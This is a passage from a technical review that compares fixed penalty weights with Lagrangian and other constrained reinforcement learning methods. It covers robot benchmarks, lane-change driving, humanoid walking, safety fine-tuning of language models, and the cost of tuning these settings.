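A designer who saw a cost of 3 against a limit of 25 would lower the penalty weight and train again. Spoor and colleagues retrained only once for each limit, so their test measures how well a single reading from a smoothed curve works. The Lagrangian methods adjusted their weights throughout training.

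The fixed weight lost most clearly on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Button, where its costs were 3.0, 4.8 and 14.1, well below the limit of 25. The results at the looser limit of 400 give a rough idea of the return a better-tuned weight could have achieved. On HalfCheetah, using the fixed-weight policy trained for the limit of 400 in about 7% of episodes and the one trained for the limit of 25 in the rest would give an average cost of 25 and a return of about 2,951, almost the same as PID's 2,965. On Walker2d, the same calculation gives about 2,759, well below the gradient update's 3,128. Undershooting the cost limit could therefore account for the loss on HalfCheetah, but mixing the two policies does not make up the difference on Walker2d.

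The fixed weight compares better with Lagrangian methods when their costs are similar. In six cases, its average cost and that of a Lagrangian method differ by less than a tenth of the limit. The fixed weight had the higher return in five of them, though never by more than the larger of the two standard deviations. On Goal with a cost limit of 25, for example, the fixed weight had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.48, while the Lagrangian method with gradient updates had a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.52. These cases provide no evidence that keeping the weight constant produces worse policies.

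### Does a changing weight lead to better training?

The first version of the study made a stronger claim for Lagrangian methods. It covered only the navigation tasks and tested 25 hand-picked weights on each, with a limit of 25. The gradient update matched the best fixed weight on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues concluded that automatic updates sometimes outperform the best constant weight because training follows a very different path.

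In that version, the gradient update started from a weight of 0.001, so the early-training argument applies. A constant weight that would be ideal for a skilled agent will still give a poor result if it keeps the agent from learning the task, so a finer search over constant weights may not help.

Stooke and colleagues similarly argue that even if the weight starts at its ideal final value, a different value may control cost better partway through training. Each update only partly trains the policy for the current weight, and the pressure towards higher cost changes as the agent gets better at earning reward.

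Separate evidence for the early-training argument comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They trained robots on the reward

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

where the behaviour reward favours qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. The baseline used the final value of w from the start. In their two-stage method, w was zero until progress on the task levelled off, and then rose gradually to the same final value. Both versions used SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous control.

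On four robot-arm tasks, delaying the behaviour reward raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% and the average combined reward from 0.282 to 0.349. The baseline scored lower on the combined reward even though it had trained on it from the start. Both versions ended with the same final weight w of 0.25, so the improvement did not require a different final weight.

The exact timing of the switch made little difference on the five tasks where Freitag and colleagues varied it. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early to get the full benefit, but it still beat the baseline. But delaying the switch did not make up for a weight that was much too large. At w = 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks was close to zero with either method.

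These experiments had no cost limit, and most used only three seeds. Freitag and colleagues also stored old experience and recalculated its reward whenever w changed, which PPO cannot do because it learns only from fresh data. They mention an earlier study of autonomous trucks in which adding reward terms in stages hardly helped. Still, their results show that a penalty with a constant final weight can get much of the benefit of a changing one if it starts late. Spoor and colleagues did not test such a penalty in any of the 2,480 runs in their revised study.

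The revised results support the learning-path explanation less clearly than those in the first version. At a cost limit of 25, the gradient update no longer beat the fixed weight on Push, where its return was 4.4 against 5.0. Its return was still higher on Button, but so was its cost, at 26.7 against 14.1, so the extra return may come from taking more risk.

One reason for the change may be the starting weight, which Spoor and colleagues raised from 0.001 to 1. At a limit of 25, the chosen fixed weights were between 0.73 and 1.70 on six of the eight tasks. On those tasks, the Lagrangian methods now started with about the same penalty as the fixed weight, instead of training for a long period with almost no penalty. Other settings changed too, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the starting weight. Hopper and Ant are the best remaining candidates for a learning-path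 effect, because runs on those tasks varied widely with the fixed weight but hardly varied with the gradient update.

The revision emphasizes cost limits. The best method differed between the two limits in every environment except Walker2d. Spoor and colleagues conclude that a test at a single limit cannot establish how good an algorithm is.

### A constant weight with a changing effect

All the runs in the revision used a form of gradient rescaling that Stooke and colleagues had designed for Lagrangian methods. It changes what a constant weight means. The ordinary penalised objective moves the policy in the direction ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, where ∇J_R and ∇J_C are the directions in which return and cost rise fastest. With rescaling, the policy moves in the direction

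(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C,

where u = λ / (1 + λ) and β is the length of ∇J_R divided by the length of ∇J_C. At a weight of 1, reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy. At a weight of 4.33, the value chosen for Button, cost pulls 4.33 times as hard as reward.

Dividing the rescaled direction by 1 − u gives ∇J_R − λβ∇J_C, so the effective penalty weight is λβ. Since β changes during training, the effective weight changes even when λ is constant. If the reward gradient halves while the cost gradient stays the same, the penalty per unit of cost also halves. The "fixed" runs therefore kept the relative influence of reward and cost on the update constant, but they did not use a fixed penalty in the usual sense, which subtracts the same amount of reward per unit of cost throughout training.

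Rescaling helps one range of penalty weights work across tasks with different reward scales. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards on a Safety Gym goal task by 0.1 and by 10, the training curves were nearly identical with rescaling. Without rescaling, a single range of weights from 0.1 to 10 could hardly have suited both Button, with returns of around 5, and Walker2d, with returns of around 3,000.

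Rescaling the gradients may also make it harder to choose a constant weight that produces a given cost. Training can settle at a compromise between reward and cost only where the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient are equal and opposite. With exact gradients, rescaling makes the weighted cost gradient λ times as large as the reward gradient everywhere, so the two can balance only if λ is 1. Wherever they conflict, a larger weight would favor reducing cost and a smaller one would favor increasing reward. Real gradients are noisy estimates, and the noise affects their measured lengths, so intermediate costs are possible at other weights, as the sweep shows. But rescaling could help explain why cost on the velocity tasks fell from hundreds to almost nothing as the weight rose from somewhat below 1 to somewhat above it.

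All three methods used the same rescaling, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The results apply less to subtracting λc from the reward without rescaling. A designer who did that would have to account for the units of reward, but the objective would stay the same throughout training.

### How well tuned were the Lagrangian methods?

Spoor and colleagues searched for the best fixed weight on each task, but did not do the same for the Lagrangian methods. In the first version, the gradient update used a starting weight of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035, which match the example settings on the *Lagrangian Methods* page of the SafePO library's documentation.

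PID used proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term throughout. Spoor and colleagues describe this configuration as the most common choice in practice. Stooke and colleagues used much higher gains in their reward-scaling test, 0.1 for the proportional term and 0.001 for the integral term. With a proportional gain of 0.0001, exceeding the limit by 20 raises the penalty weight by only 0.002, so the proportional term, which should damp oscillations, has almost no effect.

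PID's worst result was on Goal at a limit of 10, where its final cost was 27.5, probably because its gains were low. A constant weight of 4.67 brought cost down to 8.5 on the same task. When cost is 17.5 over the limit, PID's integral term adds 0.00175 to the weight at each update, or about 3 over a whole run with one update every 20,000 steps. PID was therefore probably still raising its weight when training stopped. The first version of the study had already found PID very sensitive to its settings and no better overall than the gradient update.

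The way Spoor and colleagues measured cost may also make the gradient update look better at meeting the limit than it is. They averaged cost over the last 5% of training, which covers about 88 successive policy updates. If cost swings above and below the limit during that time, the average can be close to the limit even though few of the individual policies are. A constant weight does not cause these swings, so its average is likely to be a better guide to the final policy.

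The main results all come from PPO. Spoor and colleagues also did a preliminary check of SAC on Circle, using 15 fixed weights and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape, and PPO had the better trade-off between return and cost. A weight or ranking found with PPO may therefore not carry over to algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC.

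## Does the pattern hold for language models, driving and walking robots?

Most direct comparisons of fixed penalties with constrained algorithms use benchmark tasks with simulated robots or games. Fewer studies cover highway driving, legged robots and language models. Their results are hard to compare with the benchmark results because the penalty in them is often not a constant weight multiplied by cost.

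### Changing lanes on a highway

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues trained an agent to change lanes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. At each step the agent could stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The agent earned more reward the closer the car was to its desired speed. It also had to avoid dangerous lane changes, keep right when the road was clear for at least ten seconds ahead, and change lanes no more than twice in ten seconds.

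Kalweit and colleagues built on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run return of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They excluded rule-breaking actions from that choice, both while driving and while estimating future returns. This bans such actions outright, whereas Lagrangian and projection-based methods limit an average cost.

Kalweit and colleagues compared the ban with two kinds of penalty. The first, reward shaping, subtracted one weight from the reward for every lane change and a second weight multiplied by the number of lanes between the car and the right-hand edge. The second kind added a term to the training loss that pushed the estimated value of rule-breaking actions towards zero. They call the second kind Lagrangian, but its weights stay constant throughout training.

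For each kind of penalty, they tested 50 random combinations of weights in training runs half as long as the final ones. Some combinations produced fast cars that often broke the rules, and others produced slow cars that broke few. They kept the combination with the fewest violations among those whose agents still changed lanes. In the final comparison, the agent with the ban drove fast and broke no rules. The penalised agents varied widely between runs, and either drove well below the desired speed or broke the rules many times.

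The search covered fifty combinations, far more than the three or four weights in the early robot papers, so a coarse grid is a less likely explanation for the failure. Reward shaping more likely failed because its penalty did not match the rules. The penalty applied to every lane change, including the two that the rule allowed, and to every step outside the right-hand lane, including legal overtaking. A weight large enough to stop the illegal manoeuvres would also discourage the legal ones that the car needed to keep up its speed. The loss penalties did target actual violations, but they changed the value estimates rather than the reward. Neither version subtracted a constant amount of reward per violation, which is what a fixed penalty does in the benchmarks.

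The ban also needs information that the benchmarks do not provide. A planner identified dangerous lane changes before the agent made them, and the agent only had to learn to predict the number of lane changes. In Safety Gym, an algorithm observes a cost only after incurring it.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does use an ordinary penalty. The agent had to choose among branching paths, and the most rewarding ones led through an unsafe state. Kalweit and colleagues gave standard Q-learning a penalty of minus infinity for entering that state. It reached the best safe policy, but the ban needed 25% fewer samples with one unsafe path and up to 90% fewer with ten. So when no violation is acceptable, even an infinite weight selects the right policy, but learning is slower. In the lane-keeping and quadrotor tests with a cost limit of zero, a very large weight similarly produced safe agents,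 but they followed their paths less well than they could have.

### Walking robots

Engineers usually train controllers for legged robots on a weighted sum of many terms, such as speed, stability and effort. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing the terms and their coefficients takes a lot of work. They instead trained controllers for several legged robots with a combination of rewards and constraints. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared constrained algorithms to find which suit practical use. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), from the same line of work, covers five constrained algorithms. Comparing constrained algorithms with each other does not show whether any of them beats a well-chosen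 set of weights.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a constrained method with a penalised baseline. They taught BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot, to walk with little energy, and tested it in simulation and in the real world. Their method uses PPO-Lagrangian with one constraint on energy and another that keeps the gait symmetrical. The baseline, PPO trained on a shaped reward, used about 2.3 times as much energy as their method. Model predictive control, which plans movements with a model of the robot, used about six times as much. They also tried P3O, CRPO and IPO, a method whose penalty grows steeply as the robot nears a constraint's limit, and all three used more energy than PPO-Lagrangian.

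The factor of 2.3 depends on how heavily the PPO baseline weighted energy. A larger weight would normally reduce energy use but might make the walk less stable, so a single ratio cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the weight. Huang and colleagues also tuned the energy limit step by step, much as a designer might tune a weight, rather than starting from a limit the robot had to meet. Their experiment shows that a limit found this way can produce an efficient walk on a real robot, which none of the simulated benchmarks can show. Showing that fixed weights cannot do the same would require a curve of energy use against walking performance for many weights, like the frontiers that Spoor and colleagues estimated.

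Early termination, the method with the best navigation results in OmniSafe's benchmark, can fail on legged robots. *CaT* (2024), which introduces a method that gives constraint violations a chance of ending the episode, tested strict early termination on a simulated four-legged robot with many constraints. The robot did not learn to walk at all, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so its episodes end before it can earn any reward. A version of CaT that enforced every constraint strictly also failed. These failures resemble those of Tessler and colleagues' robots under heavy penalties, and they suggest that the early-training problem comes from applying too much pressure too soon, whether through a penalty or a constraint.

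### Seven fixed weights for a language model

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Each episode is a single response to a prompt.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used human judgements to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. Costs are positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds with a Lagrangian method. In the first round, the cost limit was 0 and the weight on cost started at 1. By the end of the third, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. Each round also added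 new data, so this fall does not measure the benefit of a changing weight.

In a separate test, Dai and colleagues trained language models on reward minus a constant weight times cost, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca's on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that they still improved on Alpaca by less than the Lagrangian method did. They plot the win rates but give no figures for the size of the gap.

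The results are sensitive to the penalty weight, as in the simulated benchmarks. The evidence that fixed penalties do worse than constrained algorithms is stronger here than in the early robot papers, because the weights tested in the useful range were only about a factor of two apart. Still, a weight of 1.5 might have done better than the tested weights on either side of it.

The extreme fixed weights had another disadvantage. RLHF includes a penalty with a constant weight for drifting away from the original model. The Lagrangian objective divides the reward and the weighted cost by 1 + λ, so the drift penalty keeps its strength as λ grows. The fixed-weight formula has no such division. If the rest of the training was standard, the drift penalty was equally strong under both methods at a weight of 1, but about 50 times weaker relative to the other terms under a fixed weight of 100. This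 could explain some of the damage at 100, but it explains little at 1 or 2, where the comparison is closest.

The early-training argument is also less convincing here. Alpaca could already answer questions before this training began, so a penalty applied from the first update could not stop it from learning the basic task. Dai and colleagues instead credit their method's adjustable penalty weight. The method lowers the weight once the average cost meets the limit, which avoids making the model needlessly cautious.

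This matters more for a language model than for a robot in Safety Gym, where cost cannot fall below zero and an agent that touches no hazards gains nothing from more caution. Dai and colleagues' cost scores can keep falling below zero. At a constant weight of 5, lowering a harmless response's cost from −2 to −4 raises the total reward by 10, even if the response becomes less useful.

### A penalty that stops at the limit

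Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a constant weight, but they attach it to a different penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, trains the model to

maximise J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d).

Like P3O, CS-RLHF penalises only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit. The cost is the estimated probability that a response is harmful, with 0.5 as the threshold for safety. A plain weighted sum with a large weight can favour a model that refuses most requests over a more helpful one that is also within the limit. The CS-RLHF penalty is zero for both models, so the more helpful one scores higher whatever the weight.

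Pandit and colleagues prove that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost at or below d + ε, where d is the limit and R_max is the largest possible reward. At such a weight, a model that exceeded the limit by more than ε would have a penalised score below zero, while a model within the limit keeps its full reward. The proof assumes that this full reward is at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight must be twice as large. Their main experiment used a weight of 20. The cost was a probability with a limit of 0.5, so it could exceed the limit by at most 0.5, and the guarantee is informative only if R_max is below 10.

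They also tried a weight of 30. Their cost model then rated every response safe, even for jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. But many responses scored low on helpfulness. They compare this with a version whose weight varied between 3 and 10, which left many jailbreak responses unsafe. This comparison cannot show that a constant weight is better than a changing one, because the constant weight was also at least three times as large.

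In theory, raising the weight from 20 to 30 should not make a model more cautious once it is within the limit. One reason it might do so in practice is that the training code checks the average cost of each small batch of responses. Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are harmful, with a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. The model's average cost of 0.4 is within a limit of 0.5, but a batch of 16 responses will exceed the limit about one time in seven and trigger the full penalty.

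Another possible reason is a sign error in the limit, d. The safety threshold is 0.5, but Pandit and colleagues list d as −0.4 and −0.5. The minus sign may come from Dai and colleagues' formula, which adds d to the cost instead of subtracting it. But if the training code subtracted a negative d, the penalty would never switch off, because the cost is a probability and cannot be negative. The method would then amount to a plain weighted sum.

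CS-RLHF also replaces Dai and colleagues' cost model, which often misclassified harmless responses as harmful. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective. They tested all four on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts, and used both human evaluators and WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, to judge the responses.

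| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Constant weight above limit | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Constant weight above limit | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

With the same cost model, switching from the Lagrangian method to the constant weight raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points in one case and 20.5 in the other. Helpfulness did not fall. On Pandit and colleagues' own prompts, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. The larger gains are too big to be explained by the choice of prompts, but each row describes a single trained model, so they could partly reflect variation between training runs. The two cost models also use different scales, and the Lagrangian update is proportional to the excess cost,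 so a step size that suits one may not suit the other.

Dai and colleagues found that constant weights lost to a Lagrangian method, while Pandit and colleagues found that a constant weight won. The two results are compatible if the penalty in Pandit and colleagues' study switched off at the limit. In that case, λ stayed at 20, but each update weighted cost by 20 if the batch exceeded the limit and by 0 otherwise. Subtracting 20 times the cost from the reward at every step is a different method, and neither study compares these two kinds of penalty.

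P3O's penalty also stops at the limit, and its mixed results in CRAX and OmniSafe suggest that this is no guarantee of success.

### Changing the weight after training

A designer can also set the balance between reward and cost after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models by adjusting how the model generates responses, without changing the trained model.

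Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared a changing weight with a constant one in agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using a record of their earlier attempts as input, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The agent also predicts the immediate cost of each action, ĉ. Their method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where λ is the weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a weight of 1 changes their probabilities to about 73% and 27%. The weight starts at zero, and a Lagrangian update adjusts it after every episode.

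For the constant version, Kwon and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on the training tasks. They looked for the one with the fewest budget violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. No weight met that condition in CarGoal, so they used the one that came closest. They then ran both versions on new tasks with the same trained networks.

The five environments were a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks in which the robot could not sense goals or hazards until it reached them, and two running tasks with hidden speed limits. The results are averages over three seeds.

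| Environment | Constant λ | Return, constant | Return, adaptive | Cost, constant | Cost, adaptive | Over budget, constant | Over budget, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 1 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 0.484 | 0.461 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 220.8 | 218.5 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
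| Ant | 10 | 274.4 | 286.4 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive weight had a lower average cost in four environments, though only slightly in DarkRoom. In CarGoal and HalfCheetah it also had a lower return. PointGoal is the only environment where it was clearly better on both measures, but every method reached the goal there in fewer than 35% of episodes.

The budget varied between tests, and a constant weight cannot adjust to that. The test tasks also differed from the ones Kwon and colleagues used to choose the constant weights. Both conditions should favour the adaptive version, but its advantage was small.

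Some of that advantage probably comes from the adaptive weight imposing a heavier penalty. On the training tasks, it peaked at more than seven times the constant weight in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. The constant weight in HalfCheetah was so small that the agent behaved almost as it did with no penalty. In DarkRoom, where the two weights were of similar size, the returns and costs were nearly identical. Spoor and colleagues, who tuned their weights, also found little difference between a constant weight and a Lagrangian method once the two produced similar costs. Kwon and colleagues did not test a constant weight equal to the adaptive weight's average, which would have separated the effect of the penalty's size from the effect of its ability to change.

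Training was already over, so the early-training argument cannot explain any difference between the two versions. The adaptive weight is also handicapped by starting every test with an episode at zero, but that is not enough to explain its higher cost in Ant. The same agent averaged a cost of 3.54 there with the weight held at zero throughout, against 4.08 with the adaptive weight. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can favour an action that looks safe but leads to higher costs later.

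## Is a penalty weight harder to tune than a constrained algorithm?

A penalty weight could be harder to tune than a constrained algorithm's settings because a good weight takes more training runs to find, because good weights cover a narrower range, or because a weight that works at one constraint limit fails at another. It is fairly clear that a weight has to change when the limit does. Whether a weight takes more runs to tune depends mostly on the number of constraints and on whether one setting of the constrained algorithm works across many tasks.

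### From one requirement to three

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the search for weights grows. They wanted to train video game characters, which have to behave in particular ways as well as complete a task. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena. It also had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

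At every step where the agent broke one of these requirements, they subtracted a constant weight specific to that requirement from the reward. They tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each agent trained for three million steps.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
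| Marker | 7 | Many (weights from 0.1 to 2) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. A designer who tried the 49 pairs in random order would need about 17 runs, on average, to find one of them.

The rows differ in which requirements they impose as well as how many. Looking at a marker barely interferes with walking to a goal, and all seven weights produced an agent that did both. Lava lies in the agent's way, and Roy and colleagues did not search for a weight for lava alone. Some of the drop from many successes to two may therefore come from the difficulty of avoiding lava, which could have made even a single weight hard to find. One of the successful pairs used the smallest weight in the grid, so there may be good combinations outside it.

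Roy and colleagues then trained a Lagrangian version of SAC with five seeds. It handled each of five requirements when they were imposed one at a time: the three above, a speed limit, and a limit on time off the ground. With all five imposed at once, the agent met them but completely failed to reach the goal. Heavy fixed penalties had the same effect on robots in the early experiments.

Adding a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach the goal in 99% of episodes, fixed this. The agent then met all the requirements and did the task. It learned fastest when the weight on this new constraint could also increase the weight on the main reward. With constant weights, a similar bonus for reaching the goal would have roughly the same effect as lowering all the penalties together, which a grid of weights already partly covers. The benefit probably came from a bonus that was large early in training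 and shrank later.

The comparison is uneven, because the Lagrangian agent trained for ten million steps and Roy and colleagues did not run it on the two- and three-requirement problems from the grid. But the 343 fixed-penalty runs used over a billion steps, enough for about 100 Lagrangian runs of that length, so even with a lot of tuning the Lagrangian method would have taken fewer steps than the grid.

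### Seven runs for one target

With a single constraint, bisection can do better than a grid search. The designer finds one weight that is too low and one that is too high, trains at a weight between them, and repeats this on the half of the range that contains the target.

Ramirez and colleagues tried this outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its parameters active, and stopped when the active share was within one percentage point of 50%.

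| Run | Penalty weight | Active parameters | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Tuning the penalty weight took seven runs, whereas in earlier work cited for comparison, a constrained method solved the same problem in one. But the second run already met the limit, with practically the same training accuracy as the seventh. The last five runs were needed only to get close to 50%. They would matter more on a harder task, where an unnecessarily small network would lose accuracy.

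Bisection is also less reliable in reinforcement learning. It relies on a larger weight always lowering the cost, but in Calian and colleagues' humanoid experiments, heavy penalties made training fail and the cost rose. Costs also vary between seeds, so one unlucky run can send the search into the wrong half of the range.

### How wide is the range of good values?

In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared the range of good penalty weights with the range of good step sizes for a Lagrangian method. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each of two classes, but required its average predicted probability of the first class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as constant penalty weights and as step sizes.

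Fifteen of the 20 step sizes, ranging from about 0.002 to 100, brought the average probability to within one percentage point of the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five, the smallest, included zero and moved the weight too slowly. None of the constant weights came within a point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, gave 75% and an accuracy of only 74%.

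Nearly all the Lagrangian runs that hit the target ended with a weight of 1.83. A constant weight close to that would probably have worked too, and Ramirez and colleagues say a finer sweep might well find one. If the average probability rises steadily between 1.83 and 2.15, only weights within about 4% of 1.83 would come within a point of the target. Two more bisection steps between 1 and 2.15 would reach that range. Good weights are therefore much rarer than good step sizes on this problem, but they are not hard to find with a sensible search.

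Ramirez and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a penalty weight determines which problem the algorithm solves, while a step size only affects how well it solves that problem. This distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where training often stops while the weight is still changing. In the parcel-robot example, too large a step size lowered the average return.

They also discuss five objections to their position:

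- A penalty may suit the problem better if the designer has only a preference and no natural threshold.
- Fixed penalties work with standard training code. Ramirez and colleagues reply that Lagrangian methods can use most of the same code, and they measured 2% to 5% more time per run.
- Moderate tuning of a penalty weight is often good enough. They accept this, except where a requirement is non-negotiable.
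- Constrained problems can be hard to solve, because noisy estimates and oscillation can keep the weight from settling.
- A model that meets a constraint in training may break it on new data, though this is equally true of a model trained with a penalty.

The fourth objection is the most relevant to tuning. Ramirez and colleagues say in their conclusion that the remedies for oscillation and noise have their own settings, and that having to retune these settings for each new problem discourages people from using constrained methods.

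### What constrained algorithms need tuned

Constrained algorithms differ a good deal in how many settings they add. The table shows the settings for handling cost that Tomilin and colleagues list for the algorithms in CRAX. It omits settings that all PPO-based methods share.

| Algorithm | Settings for handling cost | Number |
|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | Penalty weight | 1 |
| CRPO | Tolerance before switching to cost reduction | 1 |
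| PPO-Lagrangian | Step size, starting weight | 2 |
| P3O | Starting penalty, growth factor, shrink factor, maximum | 4 |
| FOCOPS | Starting weight, step size, maximum weight, strength of the KL term, temperature | 5 |
| PPO-PID | Three gains, two caps, smoothing of the derivative term | 6 |

CPO and PCPO have no step size for a penalty weight, but the designer has to choose the size of the trust region, as with TRPO. The fixed penalty and CRPO have the fewest settings to tune, but how much the results change with a method's settings matters more than how many there are.

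Tomilin and colleagues tested this on the easiest level of three CRAX tasks: Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for targets. They used three seeds and changed one setting at a time, including PPO-Lagrangian's step size, by a factor of ten, and PPO-PID's integral gain, by a factor of 100. With PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, the average cost on the two Point tasks was never more than about 1.5 above the limit of 25, except on Point Goal, where PPO-PID with its smallest proportional gain had a cost of 28.3.

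Costs were less stable on Reacher Reach, where PPO-Lagrangian reached 32.0 in one configuration and P3O reached 49.8. PPO-Sauté was the most sensitive algorithm. With one value of its main setting, it had a cost of at least 84 on all three tasks. With another, it met the limit on all three but had a negative return on two.

Returns varied much more than costs, and mostly with settings unrelated to safety. PPO's clip setting, for example, limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. CRAX's main comparison set it to 0.3, which discourages changing an action's probability by more than 30% in one update. Lowering it to 0.1 had a large effect on returns in Point Push.

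| Algorithm | Return at clip 0.3 | Return at clip 0.1 | Cost at clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which does not use the clip, had a return of 50.3 at its standard settings in the same sweep. It had done best on Point Push in the main comparison, but changing the clip, a PPO setting that the other three algorithms share, put them well ahead. Their returns were also higher than the 64.5 that PPO reached in the main comparison, where it ignored cost and used a clip of 0.3.

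By comparison, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push varied only between 23.7 and 39.4 when its step size was changed. Some of that variation is noise. At its standard settings, PPO-PID had a return of 31.4 on this task in one sweep, 20.8 in a longer one and 17.2 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds.

The sweeps did not include PPOCost, although it uses the same clip. Its poor result on Point Push may be partly due to the clip rather than the penalty weight. A designer with a limited number of runs could gain more from tuning the ordinary training algorithm than from tuning either kind of cost setting.

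### Do PID gains need retuning for each task?

The case that Lagrangian methods are easy to tune is weakest for the most complicated ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID control is very sensitive to its gains and that good gains rarely transfer between tasks. They cite general works on PID control in support.

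Their results for PPO only loosely support this. Compared with the plain gradient update, PID control lowered the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks they highlight and raised it on the other two. All four differences were smaller than the variation between seeds.

CRAX gives a more direct test. PPO-PID kept its cost near the limit over a wide range of gains, but cost overshot the limit at the smallest proportional gain. CRAX measures cost per step, so on Point Goal, where an episode has 1,000 steps, that gain is equivalent to 0.001 per unit of episode cost. Spoor and colleagues used a gain ten times smaller than that, and PID missed the limit by a wide margin on their version of the task. The two studies scale rewards differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gains can be far too low even if many higher values work.

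Zhang and colleagues propose a method based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique. It gives the agent a temporary cost limit that starts at its current cost and falls smoothly to the real one. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the penalty weight, and compensates for them. The algorithm calculates one of its gains from the cost data, which removes some of the tuning, but the designer must still set two other gains and how fast the temporary limit falls.

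These settings matter too. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO with three values of one gain on CarPush, a task in which a car-like robot pushes a box. The share of training episodes over the limit was 86% at a gain of 1, 16% at 0.1 and 43% at 0.01. It was 67% with PID control and 46% with the plain gradient update, so the new method did worse than both at a gain of 1. When they tried five evenly spaced values of the speed setting, the shares were, in order, 45%, 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. A real effect of the setting would be unlikely to alternate like that, so chance probably explains much of the variation.

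Roy and colleagues also changed their Lagrangian settings between environments. They used a step size of 0.03 in the small arena, where they updated the weights every 2,000 steps, and 0.00005 in a much larger game world, where they updated them at every step. With the optimiser they used, the weights could therefore move about three times as fast in the larger world for the same amount of experience, despite the much smaller step size.

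### Constant weights with a wide range

A constant penalty weight does not have to be hard to tune. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a penalty proportional to the square of the cost above the limit. Its agents' only task is to explore as evenly as possible within a safety constraint.

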